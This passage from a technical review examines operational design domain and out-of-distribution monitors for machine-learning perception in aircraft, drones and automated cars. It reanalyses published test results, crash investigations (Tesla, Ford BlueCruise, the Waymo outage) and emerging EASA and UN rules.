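The training images came from LARD, a public collection of landing images. LARD's training set has 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of these (64 per cent) were inside the cone, and they trained on those alone. Had they kept all the images, more than a third of the training distribution would have been outside the ODD, and an OOD detector calibrated on it would have treated such approaches as in-distribution. The motorway function has the same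 problem with footage at 80 km/h, but on a much smaller scale. The 64 per cent figure covers only position and attitude, so the share of images that meet all four conditions could be lower.

The ODD monitor checks only the cone. In an aircraft, it would read the position from a satellite receiver and the attitude from motion sensors. In the experiment, it used the values stored with each image, so it had no measurement error.

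The OOD monitor calculates four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the grey levels. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, it is

H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

which is 0 for an image of one uniform grey and 8 when all 256 levels are equally common. For each property, Dario and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the training images. They then cut off the extremes at a quantile, for example 1 per cent. The monitor flags an image if any one of the four values is in the part they cut off.

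The out-of-model-scope monitor draws boxes around the features of the network's detections on the training images and flags any new detection whose features fall outside them. Dario and colleagues built the boxes from correct detections only. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* had found that leaving out the training examples a model gets wrong produces better monitors.

### Results on ordinary images

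The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with the true runway was at least 0.7, and an image counted as an error if it had a missed runway or a false detection. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images. This is slightly inconsistent with its reported recall of 0.781, which, with one runway per image, implies errors on at least 21.9 per cent of the images.

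The table uses three metrics to describe what a monitor does, each given as a percentage of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column, calculated from these three, is the residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted.

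| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
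| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Only the out-of-model-scope monitor clearly picks out errors, which make up 38 per cent of the images it rejects. Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors together reject about half of the errors, but they also reject 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting 41 per cent at random would catch 41 per cent of the errors, for a safety gain of 8.2 instead of 9.7. Dario and colleagues also take the fact that the monitors' gains nearly add up as evidence that the monitors are complementary, but the gains of independent random monitors would nearly add up too, because they would mostly reject different images.

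The ODD monitor's figures also show how the network did outside its ODD. The network was wrong on 22 per cent of the roughly 450 test images outside the cone and 20 per cent of those inside, a difference that could be chance. The network may do about as well far outside the cone, or these images may have been only just outside it. Dario and colleagues don't report how far outside they were.

The ODD monitor was not necessarily wrong to reject those images, since the designers make no claim about approaches outside the cone, but the availability cost counts every correct detection there as a loss. For an ODD monitor, it would be fairer to count only rejections inside the ODD. This monitor had none because it applied the limits to exact values.

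The OOD monitor rejected 19 per cent of these ordinary images. If the quantile removes 1 per cent at each end of each property, the monitor should reject at most 8 per cent of images like the training images. The test runways were all new, and the training images came from only 22 runways, so the monitor probably reacted to unfamiliar scenery that the network could mostly handle.

### Fog, blur and noise

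For the second test, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths. They changed the brightness, put the images out of focus, blurred them as if through frosted glass, added fog, or added grainy noise. The stored position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect these changes, and they left the monitor out of this test.

The table gives the results for the mildest and strongest versions, in per cent. Each group of three numbers is the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

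| Alteration | Network wrong | OOD monitor | OMS monitor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1 | 23.8 / 4.3 / 57.2 | 6.6 / 21.5 / 8.5 | 24.8 / 3.3 / 58.9 |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5 | 60.5 / 0 / 39.5 | 20.4 / 40.1 / 9.8 | 60.5 / 0 / 39.5 |
| Out of focus, mild | 24.6 | 7.3 / 17.3 / 26.7 | 5.5 / 19.2 / 8.2 | 10.5 / 14.1 / 31.7 |
| Out of focus, strong | 61.6 | 61.6 / 0 / 38.4 | 13.0 / 48.6 / 15.4 | 61.6 / 0 / 38.4 |
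| Fog, mild | 24.2 | 8.9 / 15.3 / 31.1 | 5.0 / 19.2 / 7.6 | 11.5 / 12.6 / 35.1 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 28.1 / 1.2 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 21.3 / 9.0 | 28.4 / 0.9 / 67.2 |
| Frosted glass, mild | 27.2 | 5.2 / 22.0 / 14.4 | 4.9 / 22.3 / 9.2 | 8.9 / 18.4 / 21.8 |
| Frosted glass, strong | 40.7 | 28.4 / 12.4 / 43.3 | 8.3 / 32.4 / 10.4 | 30.6 / 10.1 / 46.0 |
| Noise, mild | 31.9 | 31.9 / 0 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 28.0 / 11.4 | 31.9 / 0 / 67.9 |
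| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 / 0 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 76.9 / 8.5 | 81.6 / 0 / 18.4 |

The OOD monitor achieved its zeros by rejecting all or nearly all images. In mild noise, it rejected 99.8 per cent of the images, although the network was right on two thirds of them. Dario and colleagues find a high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare. That argument is reasonable for a broken camera but less convincing for a mild change in brightness, where the monitor rejected 81 per cent of the images.

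The monitor also fails to detect one harmful kind of blur. Medium-strength frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the network's error rate to 38.6 per cent, yet the monitor rejected 19 per cent of the images, the same share as when they were unaltered. This blur evidently does not change any of the four properties very much.

The out-of-model-scope monitor did worst in strong noise, where it rejected 46 per cent of the images that the network got right but only 6 per cent of those that the network got wrong. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, whose features the noise also disturbs. Another likely reason is that the monitor examines detections, and there may be none to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway altogether.

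The written ODD excludes fog, so a foggy image is an ODD violation. But the experiment counted fog as OOD data, because LARD stores no weather data and the ODD monitor therefore couldn't check for fog. This conflicts with Dario and colleagues' definition of an OOD threat as an input from inside the ODD.

The OOD monitor rejected 40 per cent of the images in mild fog, 79 per cent in medium fog and 95 per cent in strong fog. The specification forbids all approaches in mild fog, so the monitor, used as a substitute for a weather check, let through 60 per cent of the approaches it should have rejected there. In strong fog, the availability cost of 66.6 per cent consists entirely of rejections that the specification requires.

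Camera noise, by contrast, breaks none of the four conditions, so the ODD permits it, yet it was by far the most damaging shift in this experiment. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of all the test images. About a fifth of the test images were outside the cone, so even if every correct answer was on an image inside it, the network was wrong on more than three quarters of the images inside. It was wrong on only 22 per cent of the ordinary images outside the cone.

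Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems. They kept the OOD monitor simple to illustrate the principle, so a better image monitor might achieve the same safety gain with less loss of availability.

### Drone flights over an airfield

The OOD monitor in the runway study is based on one from the German Aerospace Center. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested the original monitor on a real aircraft, a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. An onboard neural network was used to detect people on the landing site, who would make a landing unsafe. The test used mannequins in place of people.

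The network had narrower limits than the aircraft as a whole, and the flights deliberately went beyond them:

| Attribute | ODD of the network | Limits of the aircraft | Test flights outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 20 to 50 m | 0 to 100 m | 10, 15 and 80 m |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | 0 to 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | −10° to 10° | −45° to 45° | 45° forward and backward |

The ODD also included geofences (virtual boundaries on the map) around parts of the airfield. Torens and colleagues based the limits on the available training data and their engineering judgment. Height matters because a person seen from 80 metres covers only about 39 per cent of the pixels that they would cover at 50 metres. The speed range is the one in which the drone regularly flies, and the first tests at those speeds gave sharp images. The limit on camera angle was an estimate of how far the drone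 tilts when it speeds up or brakes.

A safety switch trusted the network's output only if the ODD monitor and the OOD monitor both accepted the situation. The ODD monitor calculated the drone's height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the drone's altitude, measured by satellite navigation. For the four image properties, Torens and colleagues describe the quantile limits that the runway study later used. They also describe a Mahalanobis distance that combines the properties, but they do not set a cutoff for it, since the choice is a trade-off between better detection and fewer rejected images.

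Twelve flights in October 2022 produced 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues picked 587 of them at random and labelled the people in them by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51 per cent of the people, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. On the images inside the ODD, it found 87 per cent of the people, and 96 per cent of its detections were correct.

This is much better evidence for an ODD than the runway study provides, though it supports the general region more than the exact limits. The flights outside the ODD went far past at least one limit, such as 45° instead of 10°, and the results pool all of them, so they can't show whether the network would have done any worse at 55 metres than at 50. They also can't separate the effect of leaving the ODD from that of leaving the training distribution, because Torens and colleagues took the limits largely from the training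 data. Even inside the ODD, the network missed about one person in eight, so an operator would need more than one image before trusting an all-clear.

In the last flight, Torens and colleagues tested a fault that breaks no limit on height, speed or angle by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between the two would have separated the blurred images from the rest. They analysed the recorded images after the flight, and for only one kind of fault. They don't report how many people the network missed with the tape on.

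### Turning written limits into a working monitor

*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, a follow-up by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, shows the work needed to turn a written limit into a running check. Engineers enter the ODD in a modelling tool, and a program automatically translates it into RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of sensor data. Someone still has to match each attribute to the right column of the flight log by hand.

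The units and reference points may differ as well. The ODD gives height in metres above the ground, while the drone's log gives it in millimetres above sea level. If the airfield is 180 metres above sea level, the log records a height of 30 metres above the ground as 210,000. A monitor that compared the logged number directly with the limit of 50 would report a violation on every flight.

The follow-up also adds warning limits inside the hard ones. The ODD allows heights from 20 to 50 metres, and the monitor warns below 25 and above 45. Torens and colleagues checked the method on logs from the drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737, whose autopilot they commanded to leave the ODD. The monitor reported these violations. The tests show that the translation works, but they give no rates of missed exits or false alarms.

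Attributes that no sensor can measure, such as cloudiness, remain a problem. Road surface is another example, since a sensor may not distinguish cobblestones from concrete. Torens and colleagues hold that an aircraft cannot safely use the machine-learning component if it cannot determine some aspect of the ODD. Under this strict rule, the runway detector could never have operated, because its monitor had no information about the weather.

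### Learning to predict an exit

Engineers may not know where to set the limits of an operational design domain, so Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learn a monitor from simulated failures. They start from a requirement on the whole system and search for the conditions under which the system is about to violate it. An "exit" here means leaving the conditions in which the system is safe, which may differ from the conditions its designers wrote down.

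Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the runway using a wing camera. The aircraft must get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. A short program describes the test conditions, including the time of day, clouds, rain and the starting position. It also specifies how often each condition occurs, which a plain list of ranges would not, with rain in a third of the runs.

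The method has four steps:

1. Run the simulator many times, here 500, and record whether the aircraft meets the requirement.
2. Keep only the signals that a real aircraft could observe reliably, such as weather and time of day. The camera image is not among them, since it is the network's reading of the image that is in doubt.
3. Cut each run into short windows, and label each window by what happens later. A window counted as safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of 10 time steps, starting 5 steps ahead.
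4. Train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the signals, to predict the label.

When the monitor raises an alarm, a simpler and safer controller takes over. The delay of 5 steps allows time for this handover before the aircraft leaves the centreline.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It gave most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, because the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. An engineer writing an ODD would probably have listed clear afternoons among the easiest conditions, and the ODD for runway detection requires clear daylight. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet, where black skid marks hid the centreline. A second monitor also used information about skid marks over the last 10 steps. It switched to the safe controller after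 a long stretch of skid marks and later switched back.

No decision tree predicts every exit, but developers can reduce the number it misses by giving a missed exit more weight than a false alarm. If a missed exit counts nine times as much, the tree should raise an alarm wherever more than 1 in 10 similar training windows ended in an exit. Just above that threshold, nearly nine in ten alarms will be false. Torfah and colleagues also weighted missed exits more heavily and report more false alarms and fewer missed dangers, but give no rates for either. They warn against taking this too far, because people start to ignore a monitor that raises many alarms.

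Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, applies a later version of the method. In that version, the developers run the system with the monitor in place, collect the cases it got wrong, add them to the training data and train it again. The thesis also restates a formal definition from Torfah and colleagues. Let σ be a sequence of observations, φ the requirement and d the number of steps that the monitor looks ahead. Then

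ODD = {σ : in every run that produces σ, φ still holds for the next d steps}

A sequence of observations is therefore outside the ODD if even one run that produces it ends in a violation. For a vehicle that cannot detect smoke, a clear road and a smoky one may produce the same σ. If smoke leads to a crash, the definition places both roads outside the ODD. The definition handles attributes that nobody can measure, but it also excludes safe conditions that the sensors cannot distinguish from dangerous ones.

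Cluitmans simulated a car that had to avoid a parked car, in three scenarios of increasing complexity, and made it brake whenever a monitor raised an alarm. He measured how often alarms occurred and how often the car still crashed, including when the alarm came too late. In the simple scenario there were very few crashes and the alarm rate was stable. In the complex scenarios the monitors became oversensitive, and the alarm rate was very high compared with the crash rate. He suggests other kinds of classifier for such cases.

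### What each design could measure

The four designs differ in what they compare with a limit and in the form of their answer.

| Test | Compared with written limits | Check for unusual data or failure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detection | position and attitude, but not weather | image properties, network features | accept or reject |
| Drone flights | height, speed, camera angle, geofence | image properties | trust or don't trust, plus three levels for the geofence |
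| Limits translated into RTLola | height, speed, pitch, roll | none | warning or violation |
| Aircraft taxiing | nothing | learned prediction of failure | alarm or no alarm |

None of them grades the size of a departure from the ODD. The drone's geofence monitor has three levels (inside, close to the border and outside) and the RTLola monitor has warning limits, but both grade only how close an aircraft is to leaving. Once it is outside, 51 metres and 80 metres produce the same output. In the taxiing study, the simulator calculated the margin by which the aircraft met or broke the requirement, but Torfah and colleagues reduced this to true or false before training the monitor.

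*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo dissertation, says that existing research does not directly express the ODD in quantitative terms. The approach cone and the drone's limits are exceptions, but nobody has used them to measure how errors grow with distance outside the ODD. Measuring this for the runway detector would need no new images, because LARD already stores the position and attitude for each image.

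## Vehicles in service and the rules for leaving the domain

In the runway and drone tests, researchers had a complete written ODD and knew the aircraft's position for every image. Accident investigators have much less information. They can sometimes establish that a car was outside its ODD, but no public record gives the distance between its camera images and the training data, so any claim that a shift in service was near or far in that sense is a guess.

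### A road the system was not designed for

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed while the driver supervises (level 2 on SAE's scale). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified the ODDs of level 2 systems as a safety issue in its investigation.

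Tesla intended the steering feature for limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps, but the highway at Williston had ordinary junctions. According to Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017), the car was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, and nothing indicates that the driver interacted with it in the two minutes before the crash. Neither he nor the car braked. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's over-reliance on automation as the probable cause. It also found that Autopilot had worked as designed but had let the driver use it outside its intended environment.

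In this crash, the investigators concluded that the car was outside its ODD. Road type is one of the easier attributes to monitor, because a map shows the junctions long before the car reaches them. Autopilot nevertheless remained available. Cook (2017), in *Tesla's semiautonomous system contributed to fatal crash*, quotes the board's complaint that the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to look elsewhere. The camera's images of a highway in daylight probably resembled its training data, so an OOD detector might have raised no alarm before the truck appeared.

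After a second fatal Tesla crash, in 2018, the NTSB again listed the ODD among the safety issues. CollisionWeek (2020) reported that the agency's recommendations included an evaluation of Autopilot's ability to operate outside its intended domain.

### Stationary cars inside the limits

Two later crashes seem to have happened inside the limits of Ford's BlueCruise system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, killing three people in total.

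Ford's BlueCruise is also a level 2 system, but it lets the driver let go of the wheel on "Blue Zone" roads only, which are limited-access highways that Ford has mapped in detail. The car must be travelling at no more than 80 mph and be centred in a lane with visible markings on both sides, and the driver must be looking ahead.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 pm | 3 March 2024, 3:16 am |
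| Road | Interstate 10, centre lane | Interstate 95, left lane, in a work zone |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, reduced from 55 |
| Recorded speed | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Obstacle | one stationary car | two stationary cars |
| Braking or steering recorded before impact | none | none |

Both cars were below 80 mph and in hands-free mode, which BlueCruise offers only on permitted roads. We infer from these conditions that both were inside the ODD, though NTSB doesn't use that wording. The work zone doesn't change this inference, because BlueCruise has no restriction on work zones as such, although closed or narrowed lanes will usually switch it off. Under a permissive reading of the specification, a work zone with full-width lanes is inside the ODD because no condition excludes it. NTSB counts the lack of a work-zone restriction among the system's deficiencies.

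Above 65 mph, the cruise control in BlueCruise does not respond to stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way because sensor errors in identifying targets are more likely at long range, and a car that brakes hard for a road sign or a bridge endangers the traffic behind it. Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver could therefore take both hands off the wheel even though the cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle.

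Automatic emergency braking was a possible backup because it can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed. But it requires high confidence from the camera and radar together, and Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current-generation systems to reach that confidence in conditions like these.

A stopped car on a motorway at night is rare, but a car is not a new class of object. An ODD monitor would not have raised an alert, and an OOD detector might not have either. Excluding stationary vehicles from the ODD would not have solved Ford's problem, because checking that condition requires the detection the car lacked. A lower speed limit for hands-free driving is easier to enforce. At 65 mph or less, the cruise control would at least attempt a response, though it would still depend on the sensors recognising the obstacle. The NTSB recommends federal guidelines that base maximum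 speeds on what the whole system can do.

The car gave a first warning after the driver looked away for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The monitor also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up between them and the road. The NTSB thinks the Philadelphia driver was probably using her phone. If she held it in her line of sight, the monitor would have treated the COD's gaze condition as met when it wasn't.

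### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up. The delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

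Waymo's account doesn't state an ODD. The cars had a rule for dark signals and had used it in smaller outages, so it is reasonable to place the junctions inside the ODD, though this is again an inference. The new factor was the number of junctions that were dark at the same time.

Shakeri's membership test would miss this, because the COD describes the conditions of one vehicle. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests an hour and the fleet normally makes 30. If an outage raises that to 90, the backlog grows by 30 requests an hour. After two hours, the next car to send a request has 60 ahead of it and waits an hour. Every car may have met every condition in its specification the whole time. Waymo doesn't publish the real figures, so we can't calculate how long cars waited or what share of crossings went wrong.

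A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that staff might have to free particular cars first to clear the jam. That is difficult if the company's procedures treat each car as independent. Engineers could add the length of the request queue to the list of attributes and suspend the service when the queue exceeds a limit.

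Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests for confirmation. Whether it is safer depends on how often the confirmations prevented mistakes, and Waymo doesn't report that either.

### What incident records leave out

Even the thorough investigation of the Ford crashes had gaps in its data. One of the records from San Antonio ends about five and a half minutes before the crash, which is almost seven miles of driving at the speed of impact. The available forward-camera images from Philadelphia are one second apart, and the car travelled 32 metres in that time.

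The speed in Philadelphia also remains partly unexplained, because none of the car's recorders stores whether Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control is on or what speed limit it has detected. The feature lets the driver set a speed up to 20 mph above the detected limit. The highest setting would have been 65 mph if the car had read the work-zone sign, or 75 mph if it was still using the normal limit of 55 mph. The recorded speed of 72.4 mph is consistent with the 75 mph maximum, but the feature may also have been off, or the driver may have pressed the accelerator.

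Many crashes may never be reported to a regulator. NTSB found that Ford's remote data collection doesn't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report and where they get the information. It concludes that the federal data on crashes with partial automation are probably incomplete. Without both a full count of crashes and the miles driven in each condition, nobody can compare failure rates inside and outside an ODD.

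The ODD itself is often hard to establish. For example, the Mach-E owner's manual includes warnings about the limits of cruise control but doesn't specifically mention that the system ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

The NTSB wants regulators to require new cars with partial automation to record when the system was available, when it engaged or rejected a request to engage, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred. A record of rejected requests would help show whether an ODD monitor was working. The list doesn't include a measure of how unusual the sensor data were, so even a complete set of these records couldn't show whether a crash involved near or far OOD shift. Manufacturers that run an OOD detector could store its score along with the detector's name and version, which are needed to interpret the score.

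### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 34503 standardises how to describe an ODD, but it does not cover requirements for monitoring the ODD's attributes. A manufacturer therefore has to decide how accurate a rain sensor must be and how many seconds of heavy rain count as leaving the ODD.

EASA's aviation guidelines go further on monitoring by covering the distribution of a model's inputs as well as their range. Developers have to choose the distance measure and threshold for the distribution check themselves. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, treats OOD data as part of the safety assessment and discusses runtime monitoring for a system that looks for other aircraft.

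According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, the guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the machine-learning component's ODD, including proof that it has no critical gaps. Complete coverage cannot mean testing every combination of conditions, because a realistic ODD has far too many. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), also from the German Aerospace Center, criticizes the lack of further guidance for developers on how to define these domains.

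EASA is now turning this approach into formal rules. It opened its first consultation on AI in November 2025 with proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) was still presenting NPA 2025-07 alongside a proposed third issue of its guidelines.

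For road vehicles, the main development is a pair of United Nations rules on automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task within their ODD. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved them in June. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets a country approve a type of vehicle on behalf of all the countries that apply the regulation.

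Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, nevertheless describes both rules as formally adopted.

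According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the UN rules depend less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service. Paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* require the manufacturer to explain in the safety case how the chosen scenarios cover the ODD and its boundaries, and to give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that claim. The manufacturer therefore proposes the numbers and an assessor judges them. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a reason to emphasise this part.

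The safety case also has to deal with links between ODD conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records wording that WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed in April 2026 to make clear that these links can exist between particular values as well as between attributes. For example, a speed limit may apply only in rain. The San Francisco outage suggests a link that is harder to handle, between the number of dark traffic signals in a city and the number of cars that need help.

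No published account of the EASA or UN rules mentions a numerical limit on distance from the training data, and ISO 34503 deals with written conditions. A universal limit would make little sense, because the same distance can be extreme for one detector and ordinary for another. Limits on the error rate among accepted inputs, or on a vehicle's response time, would apply across designs much better.

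### Handing over or stopping

To follow the rules on leaving an ODD, a vehicle must first detect that it is leaving, preferably in advance. French traffic law requires the system to ask the driver to take over when its conditions of use are no longer met, or when it predicts that they soon won't be. *ODD description elements* (2022), by DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes this law.

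If nobody takes over, the vehicle must stop safely by itself. Engineers have long called this a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and the stable state it ends in a minimal risk condition, which the UN rules call a "mitigated risk condition". According to AUTOCRYPT's summary of those rules, a system that relies on a person as its fallback must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If the person is absent or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. A system with no such person must always be able to reach that state by itself.

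China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, has a similar requirement. If the driver of a level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the vehicle must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes while doing so. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Engineers can set a warning threshold based on how long the manoeuvre takes. Suppose the motorway function gives its driver 10 seconds to respond and then brakes at 2 m/s². At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres while it waits and another 69 metres in the 8.3 seconds it needs to stop. If rain is strengthening by 1 mm/h per minute, it will increase by about 0.3 mm/h in that time, so the car has to issue the request at 9.7 mm/h to stop before the rain reaches the limit of 10 mm/h. For a tunnel that the ODD excludes, the car has to issue the request at least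 236 metres before the entrance. A sudden fog bank gives no advance warning, so the car will have to complete the whole manoeuvre in conditions it was not designed for.

One vehicle can have several ADS features with different ODDs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to change "the ADS" to "an ADS feature" in the UN guidance on operation outside the ODD. It also records a proposal to replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The first change accounts for a car that leaves its motorway feature's ODD at an exit ramp and enters its urban feature's ODD.

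These fallback duties would not have applied to the Tesla or the Fords. Driver-assistance systems come under a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 171. The text published on EUR-Lex requires the driver to supervise the system throughout, and allows drivers to disengage from driving only with systems that can handle everything reasonably expected within their ODD. The United States is also not a party to the agreement behind the two regulations.

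The duties to hand over control or stop are tied mainly to ODD conditions and system failures, so they may not cover an unfamiliar input inside the ODD. Under the UN rules, a vehicle within its ODD must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer has to decide whether an OOD alarm should make the car slow down, request help from a remote operator or stop. Waymo had its cars request help, which worked until too many cars sent requests at once.

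Stopping can also create a hazard. For example, a car that halts in the middle of a junction may block an ambulance. In April 2026, SAE International noted that the draft UN text didn't require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or one that came into conflict with other traffic on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Unless the final text adds these requirements, another evening of robotaxis stranded in the street might produce very few incident reports.
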